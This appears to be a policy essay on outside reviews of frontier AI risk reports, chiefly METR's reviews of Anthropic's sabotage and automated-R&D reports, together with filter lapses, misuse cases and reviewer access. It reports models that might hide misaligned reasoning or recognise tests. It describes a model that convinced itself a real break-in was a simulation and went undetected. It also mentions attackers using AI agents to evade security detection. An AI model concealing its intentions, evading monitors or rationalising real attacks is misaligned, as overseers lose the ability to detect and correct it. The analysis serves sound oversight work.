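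METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A staff survey that can't distinguish 40% from 0.1% is of little use that close to a threshold. METR had recommended adding an answer such as "<1%" or letting staff enter any percentage. It had also recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

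### What Anthropic changed after reviews

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports cover the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The first concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Opus 4.6.

| | 2025 pilot report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|---|
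| Does METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main doubt | The model might hide misaligned reasoning by not writing it down | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence limits what it can do | The staff survey can't show that the risk is very low |
| Effect of revisions | Issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues | METR expected to remove 1 significant and 1 minor issue |
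| Anthropic's control over the review | Check for confidential information | Redaction and a veto | Redaction and a veto |

The pilot review also uncovered a mistake by Anthropic that no outsider could have found by reading the published text. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless. Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because a model that has learned not to write down bad intentions may still have them.

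METR had more reservations about the Opus 4.6 report than about the pilot, even though it agreed with the rating. It had agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways in the pilot, but for Opus 4.6 it agreed on five of eight and only "mostly" agreed on the other three. It was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also objected to the use of the staff survey as the main evidence that the model's ability to act autonomously was limited.

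Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, within three weeks of sharing the first draft. In its updated review, METR (2026) dropped the complaint that Anthropic had traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses rewards, and neglected other stages. It also dropped a request for a clearer account of the capabilities sabotage would require. The objections about test recognition and the survey remained, since both called for new experiments, which take longer than revising an argument.

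### Eleven months without filters

The lapse in Anthropic's biological filters, from May 2025 to April 2026, affected the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no routine review could have caught the problem. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

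The February risk report had not covered these platforms. The lapse led Anthropic to raise its February rating for weapons and to warn that similar problems were more likely to exist. The filters could have passed every test in a system card during those eleven months, because such tests measure how well a filter works when it is on. A reviewer should therefore also ask for a list of every route to the model and check that the filters run on each.

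To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all 62 of the remaining transcripts, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic also says that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor. Such a person's transcripts would look like everyone else's red teaming, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. They found nothing, but at 95% confidence, up to 34 of the 378 could still be bad. Reading the other 348 would have shown whether any were, but not how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate that number by mixing in transcripts it already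 knows to be harmful.

### What real misuse reveals about a test

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some closely resemble the extortion case. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, used Claude to steal companies' data and threatened to leak it unless the victims paid.

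These cases would give the developer of Model X several reasons to reopen its statement. One operator scanned 1.8 million phone apps and collected passwords and access keys left in their code, whereas the developer tested only break-ins through software flaws. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The developer had left out attacks through suppliers because it thought they took more resources than a small group has. It had also assumed a loss of $1.8 million per successful attack, which could be far too low if one break-in exposes 200 companies.

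The developer never tested whether the model could help attackers avoid defenders, but there is also some evidence about that step. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. This is a reason to doubt the experts' 20% estimate for the step, although the group is much more skilled than the extortionists, and getting past an automatic product is easier than getting past an alert security team.

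Developers learn most about a test's predictive value from misuse when the test result was reassuring. If a model failed an exercise before release and then carried out the same step in a real attack, that single case shows that failing the exercise doesn't rule out real help to attackers. If the model had passed, the developer would have expected such an attack, and one case is little evidence of how often a pass leads to real harm.

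Developers can't calculate the success rate of attempted misuse from the cases they catch, because successful attacks attract more attention. Suppose 40 groups try to misuse a model and 10 succeed. If the developer detects eight of the successes and three of the failures, it will see a success rate of 73% when the true rate is 25%. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. It judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but has no comparison group of the same criminals working without AI.

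Failed attempts help estimate a different factor, the number of people who try, for which Righetti had the least evidence. The Florida radio station WDBO reports that, according to Anthropic, unnamed actors tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. One request was for help making a virus more harmful. However, a request alone doesn't show whether the person meant harm or would have gone further.

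### Why a quiet record says little about catastrophes

METR wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. The strength of such evidence depends on whether people would have noticed those incidents or abilities.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can automate a field of research. If it can, there is an 80% chance that someone will report it within three months. Three months without a report then lowers the 20% to about 5%. But three months without a rare catastrophe is almost no evidence that the risk of one is low. As with the epidemic estimates, even ten years without one would only slightly favour a low annual risk over one several times higher.

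A record can also show no incidents because nobody was looking for them. The earliest break-in by Anthropic's models during cyber evaluations happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, but in this case the model mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse.

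A developer that cites a lack of incidents should say how it looked for them, how much of its traffic it searched, and how often the search finds incidents that testers plant.

### Access, time and independence

METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of the February report, where the missing filters would have been covered. It probably would not have found the lapse from documents anyway, since Anthropic itself didn't know about it. Reviewers who depend on written answers can catch a weak argument, and sometimes a wrong answer, but they will struggle to find a problem that nobody at the company has noticed.

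Outside reviewers also have trouble verifying what the company tells them. During the pilot, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, but it had interviewed only one by publication. It also couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. As late as October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

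Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, says the team has six people with nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

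When outside reviewers get closer access to a developer, readers can be left with less evidence to check for themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, particularly since much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

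That trust depends on independence, and Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These are sensible conditions, but the company still chooses who reviews it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, as thezvi notes. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

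Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model spent 24 minutes on the review and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. The criticism was useful, and Anthropic published it. But a Claude model isn't an independent reviewer of the risks of Claude models, even with that access.

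Reviewing several companies at once can stop each from setting its own terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms for reviewers who work inside a developer, usually in its offices. They would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body.

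Early trials suggest that this can work, although they were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face was more constrained. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

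Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access a reviewer needs, by varying the number of queries, the reviewer's computing power and access to the model's internals. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when the reviewer was estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer that swaps in false answers. These experiments used small models built for the purpose, plus four language models in a test of lie detection, so they don't show what a review of dangerous capabilities requires. But they are a good argument against giving every review the same level of access.

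Charnock and colleagues would start the reviews with monitoring, security controls on internal agents, and alignment, and extend them to other areas later. Reviews of those three areas would not reveal that Model X's developer never tested its model against a security team. To discover this, a reviewer needs the full list of steps, a version of the model without filters, and permission to run its own tests. A median run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network cost $168. At that price, 30 attempts would cost about $5,000, so once someone has built the defended network, the main obstacle is getting the developer's permission.
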